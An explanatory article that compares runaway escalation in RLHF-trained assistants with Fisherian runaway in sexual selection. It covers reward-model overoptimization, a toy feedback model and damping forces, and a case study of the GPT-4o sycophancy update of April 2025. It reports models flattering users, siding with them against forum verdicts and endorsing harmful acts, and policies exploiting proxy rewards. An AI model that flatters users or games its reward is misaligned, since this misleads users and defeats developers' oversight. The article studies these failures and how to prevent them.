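# Damping forces against runaway escalation in preference-trained AI models

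## How preference training can feed on itself

Preference training adjusts a language model to produce responses that people rate higher. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw text predictors into chat assistants such as ChatGPT. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second model predicts people will prefer. This method suits goals that nobody can write down exactly, because most people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one.

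The people who rate responses also use the models, which can create a feedback loop. If months of using a flattering assistant make people somewhat fonder of flattery, their next ratings will reward more of it, and the next model will flatter them more. Biologists call a similar loop Fisherian runaway. In 1930, the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher argued that when females prefer males with some ornament, their offspring inherit both the ornament and the preference for it, so each increases the other at a growing pace. The escalation continues until the ornament harms males' chances of survival more than it helps them mate.

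Biologists have worked out formally which other forces can stop the runaway process. AI developers use or have proposed rough counterparts: penalties for drifting from a reference model, fresh or more diverse raters, ratings given after reflection, checks against ground truth, and written specifications that override ratings. Judging any of these requires knowing how the loop runs and what would count as stopping it.

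### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set this pattern in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and then ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many.

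A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects rewards to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the difference is 0, the model predicts an even split. If it is 1, the model predicts that people choose the higher-scored response 73 percent of the time, and if it is 2, 88 percent. Developers fit the reward model by making the choices people made as probable as possible, which in practice means minimizing −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over all comparisons. The loss for a single comparison is 0.13 when the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores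 the chosen response 2 points below.

The formula does not include raters' reasons for their choices. Suppose 60 of 100 raters pick a response that agrees with the user over one that corrects a mistake. The fitted reward for agreeing is then higher by log(60/40), or about 0.41, whether the raters found that response kinder, clearer or just pleasant to read.

In the last step, the policy (the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt) generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually add a penalty, based on KL divergence, for moving away from a reference model, most often the one training started from. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the ideal result of this process, which multiplies each response's probability under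 the reference model by exp(β·r), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the response's reward and β is the optimization strength, the inverse of the weight on the penalty.

For the 60–40 raters and a starting model that agrees with the mistaken user half the time, that formula gives a trained model that agrees 60 percent of the time at β = 1, the same rate as the raters. The rate rises to 88 percent at β = 5 and 98 percent at β = 10. The raters' mild preference becomes near-certain agreement in the model, even though their preferences haven't changed.

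Shapira and colleagues prove that when optimization is weak, the average level of any trait shifts by β times the covariance between the trait and the reward across the original model's responses. Sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, therefore becomes more common if the reward model scores agreement above correction on average. Because optimization can amplify this bias but does not create it, they look for its source in the ratings.

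Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the comparison and training steps "can be iterated continuously", with new comparisons drawn from the current best policy, although most of their comparisons came from models that had learned only from written examples. Later projects have repeated the steps more extensively. Lambert describes vendors who deliver comparisons in weekly batches, and counts 14 stages of collection for Meta's Llama 2. He also notes that the data comes from consumer use as well as paid work. The use of consumer data became notorious with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew as too sycophantic. The previous model can therefore influence its successor both through the responses it wrote for comparison and through the people comparing them, who may have spent the intervening months talking to it.

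### Pushing too hard, and moving the target

A reward model is a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what people value, and training too hard against it eventually makes the real result worse. This is overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by replacing the people. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the human judge, or "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, other reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from the labels, and the policy trained against one of these proxies. As optimization went on, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy went on reporting progress. For best-of-n sampling, in which the system draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the curve was

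gold score = d·(u − v·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and u and v are constants for a given reward model. The peak lies at d = u/(2v). At twice that distance the whole gain has gone.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that with M comparisons and a limit of K nats of KL divergence, the attainable improvement grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. By this rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by about 40 percent. Once K passes about log M, further optimization brings little benefit and risks overoptimization. The rule closely fit their tests, which used a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons.

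In both sets of experiments, the judge is a frozen network, so a falling gold score means the model got worse by a fixed standard. Runaway escalation has no such standard, because people's taste changes along with the model. When that happens, their ratings can rise in every round while the responses move further from what the same people would have wanted at the start. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because it only measures the changed taste more accurately.

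An intermediate case is easy to confuse with runaway because it also involves a loop. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study repeated RLHF in which each policy generates the data for the next reward model, while what people value stays fixed. The policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, these responses fill the next dataset, and retraining on it can entrench the error. They call the outcome alignment collapse. In their experiments with small networks, it was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent what people valued. Asking people directly about the responses still exposes the failure because their tastes haven't changed, whereas under runaway their tastes have shifted too and they answer favourably.

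The weakest part of the case for runaway escalation is the evidence on how far people's tastes shift. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI help altered the tone and vocabulary of people's writing, and in which biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions on the subject they were writing about. Those effects of exposure are real, but they concern prose style and opinions rather than ratings of chatbot responses. Lambert still lists how repeated labelling shifts a rater's own preferences among the field's open questions.

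### A two-line model

The following toy model is illustrative, and its numbers don't come from data. Let m be the average level of some trait, such as warmth or agreement with the user, in the AI model's responses. We measure m relative to the original model, so it starts at 0. Let w be taste, meaning how strongly ratings reward the trait. Each round of training and use updates both m and w.

m(next) = (1 − k)·m + g·w

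w(next) = (1 − a)·w + a·(w0 + c·m)

In the first line, k is the strength of the pull back toward the original model. Every round starts from the original at k = 1, and nothing pulls back at k = 0. The training strength g sets how much of the trait one unit of taste adds per round. The term g·w is a simplified form of the result from Shapira and colleagues. If the reward is w times the trait, the covariance is w times the trait's variance, so g equals β times that variance.

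In the second line, w0 is the taste people would have without exposure, c is the effect of exposure on taste, and a is the speed at which taste adapts. Wei and colleagues use a similar equation for taste, but theirs has no w0, so taste drifts all the way toward whatever the model produces. Keeping w0 assumes that other sources, such as books, friends and other software, continue to shape people's taste.

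At an equilibrium neither quantity changes from one round to the next. The second line then gives w = w0 + c·m, and the first gives k·m = g·w. Substituting one into the other,

m* = g·w0 / (k − g·c)

For positive g and w0, and with k and a between 0 and 1, this equilibrium is stable only when g·c is below k. If the trait rises by one unit, taste eventually rises by c, and training on that taste adds g·c per round, while the pull removes k per round. The increase dies away if the pull is larger. The ratio g·c/k is the loop gain, which measures how much of a change in the trait comes back after passing once through taste and retraining. The equilibrium equals the fixed-taste level, g·w0/k, divided by one minus the loop gain.

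This example uses k = 0.2, g = 0.1 and w0 = 1. The last column also uses a = 0.5 for the speed of taste.

| Effect of exposure, c | Loop gain | Equilibrium, m* | Behaviour over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | half the remaining gap closes in about 3 rounds |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | half the gap closes in about 8 rounds |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 10 | half the gap closes in about 96 rounds |
| 2 | 1 | none | the trait climbs by about 0.07 every round |
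| 3 | 1.5 | none | the trait doubles about every 11 rounds |

Raising c from 0 to 1 doubles the final level of the trait. Raising it from 1 to 1.9 multiplies the level by ten, and at c = 2 the equilibrium disappears. Above c = 2 the formula gives a negative number, but the trait moves away from that point and does not settle there.

Near the threshold, an observer would learn very little from early data about whether a loop will level off. Starting from m = 0 and w = 1, the trait stands at about 1.4 after 20 rounds when c is 1.9, and at about 1.5 when c is 2, but only the first loop eventually levels off. Twenty rounds is more than the 14 stages of data collection behind Llama 2.

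When k = 0, nothing pulls the model back toward the original, so the trait climbs by g·w0 in every round even if c is 0 and people's tastes never change. A rise in the trait from one model to the next therefore doesn't prove runaway escalation. Developers may only be continuing to train for something people have always liked.

### Slowing, displacing, restoring

A proposed damping force can affect this system in one of three ways, and the differences are easy to miss when the only evidence is that some trait increased less than before.

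A damping force *slows* the escalation if it changes how fast the trait grows but not where it ends up. For example, with c = 3, cutting a from 0.5 to 0.1 stretches the doubling time from about 11 rounds to about 23, but there is still no level at which the trait would stop growing. Smaller training steps that shrink k and g in the same proportion also slow the escalation, as does a one-off return to an older model, because the loop then follows the same path again.

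A force *displaces* the equilibrium if it moves the point where the trait settles without affecting whether such a point exists. Halving w0, for example by hiring raters who initially care less for the trait, lowers m* from 1.0 to 0.5 when c is 1. When c is 3, the trait still runs away, but starts lower.

And it *restores* a stable equilibrium if the trait had no stable level before and now returns to one after a disturbance. In the two-line model, this means bringing g·c below k. With c = 3, either doubling k to 0.4 or halving g to 0.05 gives an equilibrium at 1.0. The pull k can restore an equilibrium because it is a restoring force, which grows with the distance the trait has travelled. A push of the same size in every round could not restore one.

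A stable equilibrium can still be a bad one. At c = 1.9 the loop is stable, but it settles with the trait at 20 times its fixed-taste level and taste at 20 times w0. Real traits also have ceilings, which the two lines leave out. For example, a model can agree with its users at most 100% of the time. For a yes-or-no trait, Shapira and colleagues show that the shift from training scales with p·(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that have the trait beforehand. The shift therefore shrinks as p approaches 1, and a runaway trait of this kind would reach its ceiling and stay there.

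Wei and colleagues prove something close to this for a system in which users pick favourites from a model's outputs, the next model trains only on those picks, and users' taste drifts toward the average output. Each possible output then has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that output and users' taste is fixed on its features. If no other output shares those features, the system converges to that equilibrium from any starting point close enough to it, so an output with a large enough head start takes over. They also ran the loop with an image generator and simulated users. When the users began with a taste for airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds, and when they began with a taste for cats, cats took over.

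The experiment is weaker evidence about moving tastes than it looks. The simulated taste moved only 1 percent of the remaining distance each round, and it already favored only the winning class, so a fixed taste with no pull back, as in the k = 0 case, would probably have produced most of the collapse. The theorem does not depend on those settings. In the end states it describes, users give the one remaining output the highest reward their taste allows, so a developer who watched only the ratings would see nothing to correct.

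## What stops runaway ornaments in animals

Fisher described runaway ornaments in words, and biologists could not confirm that the process would work until Russell Lande put it into equations half a century later. In *Models of speciation by sexual selection on polygenic traits* (1981), Lande considered a species in which males give their offspring only genes and every female finds a mate, whatever her taste. Natural selection then acts on the male ornament, because some size is best for survival, but it does not act directly on female preference.

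The preference evolves anyway, through the joint inheritance Fisher described. Females who prefer long tails tend to mate with long-tailed males, so the genes for the tail and for the preference become correlated over the generations, even though only sons grow the tail and only daughters have the preference. When long-tailed males father more offspring, the preference therefore spreads too.

### A line of equilibria

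Let z be the average ornament in the population and y the ornament that the average female likes best. The total selection on the ornament, s, is the sum of two pulls. This is a rearranged form of the equation in Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues (2009), *Drift promotes speciation by sexual selection*:

s = (y − z)/ν² + (θ − z)/ω²

The first pull is toward what females prefer. The second is toward θ, the ornament with which males survive best. The widths ν and ω measure how tolerant females and the environment are of departures from these values, and a larger width means a weaker pull. Each generation, the averages then change as follows:

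change in z = ½·G·s

change in y = ½·B·s

G is the genetic variance of the ornament, meaning how much males differ in it for inherited reasons. B is the genetic covariance between ornament and preference. The ½ appears because selection acts on only one sex.

Evolution stops when s = 0, which happens whenever

y = (1 + α)·z − α·θ, with α = ν²/ω²

This is a line, and every point on it is an equilibrium. For any ornament, however extreme, there is a strength of preference that exactly offsets natural selection against it. Whether a population approaches the line depends on B/G, the change in preference per unit change in the ornament. If B/G is below 1 + α, the population moves toward the line and stops there. Above that value, preference grows faster than the balance requires, and the population runs away.

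For example, if ω² = 50 and ν² = 10, both within the range Uyeda and colleagues simulated, then α = 0.2. In this example θ = 0 and G = 0.4, and the unit of measurement is one standard deviation of the male ornament. The males start at their natural optimum, but females have come to prefer an ornament of 1. With B/G = 0.5, the ornament grows by 0.02 in the first generation and the preference by 0.01. The distance to the line halves about every 49 generations, and the population settles at z = 1.43 and y = 1.71. With B/G = 1.5, the distance doubles about every 116 generations, and the ornament reaches 3.3 after the first doubling and 10 after the second.

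The equilibria form a line because selection does not act directly on preference. Preference changes only when the ornament changes, and by B/G times as much, so selection cannot change the quantity y − (B/G)·z. The starting value of that quantity determines where on the line a population stops. If females in the stable example had begun with a preference for 2 instead of 1, both final values would have doubled. Natural selection on the ornament is a restoring force, but it does not return the population to θ. In the two-line model of preference training, by contrast, the exposure-free taste w0 anchors taste, so a stable loop has a single equilibrium.

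Nothing resists movement along the line either, so genetic drift, the chance differences in which animals breed, can carry a population along it. Uyeda and colleagues' formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 among separate populations of 1,000 breeding animals after 1,000 generations, if preference has the same genetic variance as the ornament in the stable example. The spread grows as B/G approaches the runaway threshold.

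An extra restoring force elsewhere in the system does not necessarily prevent a runaway. In *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism*, Lande and Arnold (1985) gave females a version of the ornament too, with its own optimum for survival. Because the same genes affect both sexes, selection on the females' version slowed the runaway in males, but it did not move the line or the threshold, provided that no gene directly affects both preference and ornament.

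The threshold depends much more on how females choose. In the version above, they prefer a fixed ideal that males can reach (an absolute preference). If they instead prefer males who exceed the current average by some amount, the ideal rises as the ornament grows, and runaway requires only B/G > α. In the numerical example, this lowers the threshold from 1.2 to 0.2, so the population that settled at 1.43 would run away.

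Lande also considered open-ended preferences, in which a female's tendency to choose a male is proportional to exp(y·z), where y is her preference and z is his ornament. This version also has the lower threshold for runaway. Preference training has the same mathematical form when the reward r is taste times trait, because it multiplies each response's probability by exp(β·r). This version is therefore the closest biological match for a rater who always favors the warmer of two responses, and runaway is relatively easy in it.

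Mark Kirkpatrick published a simpler model in 1982, with one gene for the ornament and one for the preference. It too has a line of equilibria, but Mead and Arnold (2004) point out in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection* that models of this kind cannot produce a runaway trait. Males either have the ornament or lack it, so it can at most spread to every male.

### When choosing has a cost

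Females who inspect many males lose time and energy, and they may attract predators while doing it. To include this, let b be the cost of choosing, so that a female with preference y loses roughly b·y² of her expected reproductive success, and let H be the genetic variance of preference. From here on, y measures how far above the current average females prefer their mates to be, which makes s = y/ν² + (θ − z)/ω². The equations become

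change in z = ½·(G·s − 2b·B·y)

change in y = ½·(B·s − 2b·H·y)

Unless the genetic correlation between ornament and preference is perfect, the two can both stop changing only if s and y are both zero. The line therefore shrinks to a single point, where females have no preference and males have the ornament that is best for survival. Day (2000), in *Sexual selection and the evolution of costly female preferences*, notes that this happens however small the cost b is. The size of b affects only how long the ornament takes to disappear.

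*Signaling efficacy drives the evolution of larger sexual ornaments by sexual selection* (Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski, 2013) describes two phases. Selection on the ornament first brings the population quickly to the old line, and the much weaker selection on preference then moves it slowly along the line to the point. If B/G is above the threshold, however, the population never reaches the line. A small cost of choosing still pulls preference toward the point, but too slowly to stop the runaway.

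This result created a puzzle, because real females do choose, apparently at some cost, and real ornaments persist. Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee proposed a solution in 1991. Random mutations are more likely to spoil an elaborate ornament than to improve it, so each generation they reduce the average ornament by some small amount u. A female who picks a well-ornamented male then has sons with fewer of these harmful mutations, and that benefit can pay for the cost of choosing. Subtracting u from the first equation and solving again gives

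y = u·B / (b·(G·H − B²))

With G = H = 0.4, B = 0.04, u = b = 0.001 and the same widths as before, the population settles at y = 0.25, and the average ornament is 1 standard deviation above the survival optimum. Doubling the fitness penalty for choosing reduces this exaggeration to about 0.4 standard deviations, and multiplying the penalty by five eliminates it.

Although mutation pushes the ornament down in every generation, the ornament ends up larger than it would have been without the push, because the push keeps choosiness worthwhile. Tazzyman and colleagues observe that this argument explains how an ornament persists better than how it starts, since there is no obvious reason for mutations to be biased when the ornament is still at its natural optimum. Day found another explanation for costly preferences, which evolve easily if the best ornament for survival varies across a species'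 range.

How much any of this matters in nature depends on the strength of direct selection on preference. When Mead and Arnold reviewed the field, they found some measurements of what animals lose by choosing mates, but none of the strength of this selection.

### Runaway through experience

In all these models, preference changes only by inheritance, which has no equivalent among people who rate chatbots. Bailey and Moore (2012), in *Runaway sexual selection without genetic correlations*, come much closer to the AI case. They let a female's preference depend partly on the males she has met:

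preference = inherited part + Ψ·(ornament of the males she met) + other influences

The coefficient Ψ (psi) ranges from −1 to 1. When it is positive, females who grow up among showier males come to prefer showier males. The slope B/G in Lande's condition then becomes B/G + Ψ, so even with zero genetic correlation, the population runs away when Ψ exceeds α.

Without the genetic correlation, this is the taste equation of the two-line model in other symbols. The inherited part corresponds to w0, Ψ to c (the effect of exposure), and α to k/g (the pull back divided by the training strength). Bailey and Moore stress that Ψ does not move the line of equilibria. But it does change where a population reaches the line. In the relative-preference version with α = 0.2 and an inherited preference of 0.1, the ornament settles at 0.5 if Ψ is 0 and at 1 if Ψ is 0.1.

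There is good evidence that experience changes preference. In some populations of the field cricket *Teleogryllus oceanicus*, a mutation leaves males unable to sing, so how much song a young female hears depends on how many males carry it. Bailey and Moore cite experiments in which females became choosier after hearing more attractive songs. Estimates of Ψ for this species range from about −0.6 to 0.4, depending on the population, so experience would damp a runaway in some populations and drive one in others.

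Fish show similar effects. Female swordtails usually prefer males with a long extension of the tail fin, but in studies that Tazzyman and colleagues reviewed, females that had met only short-tailed males preferred short tails. Experience can therefore shift preference toward whatever trait is common. Females that had been exposed to a predator also preferred short tails.

These experiments show that Ψ exists, but not that it caused a runaway. Applying the same model to people would also require a value of Ψ for ratings of chatbot responses, which the cricket experiments can't provide.

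Runaway evolution may not require female choice. In *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf (2021) modeled males who adjust their aggression to the size of a rival's signal, such as a horn or a patch of color. As in Lande's model, the trait alters the selection acting on it. Larger signals change the contests every male faces, which can select for still larger signals, provided that signal size reliably indicates fighting ability. Aggression itself does not run away in the model, because its cost rises with the average level of aggression until it cancels the benefit.

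### How often the conditions hold

Mead and Arnold found that every quantitative model in their review allowed both stable and runaway outcomes. They thought stable outcomes were probably more common in nature, because runaway requires more extreme genetic values. B/G equals r·√(H/G), where r is the genetic correlation between ornament and preference, G is the genetic variance in the ornament, and H is the genetic variance in preference. With α = 0.2 and r = 0.2, a runaway under absolute preferences would require H to be 36 times G. Under relative preferences, equal variances would be enough to reach the threshold.

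In *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, Roff and Fairbairn (2014) tested this with simulated populations of 10,000 animals over 10,000 generations. Each trait depended on 100 genes, and the genetic variances could evolve, whereas Lande had held them constant. A female could inspect at most 5, 20 or 100 males. Most combinations of settings produced genetic correlations below 0.2.

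When females had absolute preferences, no run met the conditions for runaway, and ornaments moved by only about half a standard deviation. When females had relative preferences and the ornament had no effect on survival, every run produced a runaway, and the average ornament moved 167 standard deviations. Mutual reinforcement explains little of the second result, since preference moved only about 3 standard deviations and the genetic correlation stayed near zero. With no opposing force, a nearly constant preference can keep changing the ornament indefinitely, as in the two-line model at k = 0.

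In the runs that combined relative preferences with natural selection, no population ran away when females inspected at most 5 males, even where Lande's formula predicted it. When they inspected 20 or 100, every population ran away, although the formula predicted this in only 15 percent of these cases. Natural selection opposed the change throughout, but the ornament still moved more than 6 standard deviations, and Roff and Fairbairn stopped each run once fewer than 1 percent of males survived. They allow that an infinitely large population might eventually have reached an equilibrium. A finite population would go extinct before reaching that equilibrium.

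In 20 species with available data, females inspected an average of 4.5 males, so most wild populations would be closer to the stable runs. It is less clear which runs preference training resembles, because a rater sees only a few responses at a time, but an algorithm that trains against a reward model can search through far more.

Runaway can also slow because selection needs inherited variation, which strong mate choice tends to use up. If G, H and B all shrink in proportion, the ratio B/G stays the same, so the process slows without becoming stable. If the variance in preference shrinks faster than the variance in the ornament, B/G can fall below the threshold and a stable equilibrium returns. Roff and Fairbairn found, however, that when preference varies more than the ornament, mate choice can increase the ornament's inherited variation, because females with unusual tastes pick unusual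 males. Mutation also supplies new variation, so a process that has stalled for lack of it can start again.

### Rising costs and cycles

Biologists often model the eventual limit on an ornament as a reduction in survival that is negligible near the optimum and then grows steeply, for example with the fourth power of the ornament's size. Predation is one likely cause. This reduction stops the ornament's growth, but if choosing the ornament also carries a small disadvantage, the two together can produce endless cycles.

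Under a fourth-power cost, the line of equilibria bends into a curve that is nearly flat around the survival optimum and steep further out. The flat part is unstable because natural selection is too weak there. A population near the optimum therefore runs away until it reaches the steep part of the curve, where it stops. The cost of choosing then slowly weakens female preference, and the ornament shrinks along the curve until the population reaches the edge of the unstable part. The population then runs away in the opposite direction, and females come to prefer ornaments smaller than the optimum. If B/G is constant, the population stops twice as far from the optimum as it was when it left the curve, and the sequence repeats in reverse.

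In Bailey and Moore's version, a positive effect of experience makes these swings wider and a negative effect makes them narrower. Pomiankowski and Iwasa found the same two outcomes, a stable equilibrium or continual cycling, for several ornaments evolving together (*Runaway ornament diversity caused by Fisherian sexual selection*, 1998). There is little evidence of cycles in nature, and Mead and Arnold called for studies that follow populations long enough to see one. A decline in a trait doesn't prove that a damping force has restored stability, because the population could in principle be partway through a cycle.

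A large enough disturbance can also keep a population from returning to a stable point. Tazzyman and colleagues modeled ornaments that become more noticeable as they grow. A population close to the survival optimum returned to it after a small increase in the ornament, but a larger increase started a runaway. The more steeply visibility rose with ornament size, the smaller the increase needed to start a runaway.

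### From ornaments to preference training

In animals, a single mating passes on both the ornament and the taste for it, which creates B. No such inheritance links raters to models. A person who rates a response can influence the taste of the next generation of raters only by changing the model they will use. The condition without genetic correlation therefore applies to AI, and exposure alone has to exceed the threshold. This makes the loop easier to break, since people who have never used the model have not been exposed to it. It also removes the benefit that sustains costly choice under biased mutation, because raters do not produce offspring that inherit better ornaments.

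The other large difference is that developers can intervene deliberately. Nobody does this in wild populations, but experimenters have done it in the laboratory. The review by Tazzyman and colleagues includes a study of stalk-eyed flies, whose females normally prefer males with widely spaced eyes. When experimenters bred from males with a shorter eye span, the females in those lines came to prefer a shorter eye span too, because the trait and the preference were genetically correlated. A developer who retrains a model to flatter less can't count on such a correlation. Users' taste would change only as far as their experience of the new model changed it, and until then they would keep rewarding the old behavior in their ratings.

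| Force in animals | Effect in the biological models | Nearest counterpart in AI training | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection toward a fixed optimum | Restores a line of equilibria if it is strong enough | Penalty for moving away from a reference model | Survival sets the animal optimum. Developers choose the reference and can replace it in any round. |
| Survival cost that rises steeply, as from predators | Limits the ornament, sometimes with cycles | Checks against ground truth | Predators are always present. Checks cover only what developers test, and warmth has no correct value. |
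| Cost of choosing | Turns the line into a point, often with no exaggeration | Ratings given after reflection | Choosy females leave fewer offspring. Raters have to notice the harm and change their minds. |
| Biased mutation | Moves the point toward a larger ornament | Training on other data that dilutes the trait | Raters gain no inherited benefit from choosing well. |
| Weak or negative effect of experience on preference | Restores stability if B/G + Ψ falls below the threshold | Fresh raters with little exposure to the model | Females grow up among the males they choose from. Developers can recruit people from outside. |
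| Exhaustion of variation | Usually slows the process | Loss of variety in the model's responses | Mutation restores variety slowly. Developers can add new responses at once. |
| Selective breeding by experimenters | Can reverse both trait and preference | Developer specifications that override ratings | Genes carry the preference along with the trait. Users' taste follows only through exposure. |

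## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, by 30 April (quoted in Willison, 2025), and published a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. According to OpenAI, one training signal had kept sycophancy down until the company added others that outweighed it.

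### Training and release

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each update, the company trained the model on several reward signals at once, which measured whether responses were correct, helpful, safe and consistent with OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users liked them.

For the April version, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed together they weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not say what that signal was.

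The offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions in areas such as math, coding and chat, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*. Four of them said that users in the A/B tests preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Only the expert testers had doubts, and some of them told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.

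Accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it.

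OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Complaints started immediately. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday, 28 April, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback restored a version of ChatGPT from late March, which was not a neutral starting point. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in math, science and coding.

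OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its review process. These measures can stop a sycophantic model from reaching users, but they don't change the training incentives. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback, which would change the reward. Finally, it promised to offer a choice of default personalities.

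### Adding a signal to the reward

Adding new signals to a reward can reduce the influence of an existing one, even if nobody changes that signal. Suppose a flattering response scores 1 point below an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points above it on user feedback, and the reward is a weighted average of the two. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI published neither scores nor weights. The honest response gets the higher reward as long as user feedback has less than a third of the weight.

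If a model flatters half the time before training and the optimization strength is β = 10, training lowers that rate to 27 percent when feedback has 30 percent of the weight, but raises it to 88 percent when feedback has 40 percent. Several small changes could therefore each look harmless but together make the model much more flattering, as OpenAI believes they did.

The share of the reward that comes from user feedback also affects whether the loop is stable. In the two-line model, let q be the share that follows users' current taste, and suppose their taste does not influence the rest. The loop gain then falls from g·c/k to q·g·c/k. With k = 0.2, g = 0.1 and c = 3, the loop runs away when the whole reward follows users' taste but is stable if q is below two-thirds. Adding enough user feedback can therefore destabilize a loop that an outside signal had stabilized. It is unclear whether OpenAI's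 primary signal was independent of users' taste. If it came from paid raters who also used ChatGPT at home, it could have shifted along with their taste.

The April update was not a runaway, because it was a single round of training and the new version was live for about four days, which left little time for anyone's taste to change. Many users also disliked the flattery immediately instead of growing fonder of it. Two successive updates were too sycophantic, which is more suggestive of a runaway, but a fixed liking for flattery could also explain that.

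OpenAI's explanation of the cause is tentative too. The company called it an "early assessment" and published no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs data. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a similar diagnosis, also from inside the company, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

### How much people like flattery

The April update suggests that users reward flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared how 11 models and people responded to 3,027 requests for advice. People endorsed what the writer had done or planned to do 39 percent of the time, and the models did so "48%" more often. This probably means 48 percentage points, since the chart shows each model's difference from the human rate, which would put the models at about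 87 percent.

They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. When users described harmful or dishonest acts, the models endorsed the act 47 percent of the time.

The rates for advice and harmful acts count only responses that clearly took a side. For a typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 advice requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about harmful acts. The rates therefore show which side models favor when they take one, but not how often they flatter overall. The April update did not contribute to these results, since the study tested a GPT-4o version from November 2024, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

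Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a response that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical model for eight rounds. The table shows the difference support made, in points on seven-point scales.

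| Participants' rating | Imagined disputes (two experiments) | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 and +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 and +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |

In the real conflicts, the model's support made people about 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again and 10 percent less willing to make amends. Participants often described the flattering model as objective, fair or honest, so raters can reward flattery without recognizing it. The study probably overstates how much raters reward flattery, because it compared flattery only with criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral responses as agreement.

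Participants gave these ratings after a single response or conversation, so the ratings measure how much people already like flattery (w0 in the two-line model). They do not measure c, the effect of exposure on taste, which could be zero even if people enjoy flattery.

### Whether exposure changes taste

To measure c, researchers could give one group a flattering model and another group a neutral one for several weeks, then ask both groups to choose between the same pairs of responses. If 60 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the second chose the flattering response, the fitted reward for flattery would differ by about 0.2. Two large experiments come close to this design, but neither includes the final choice.

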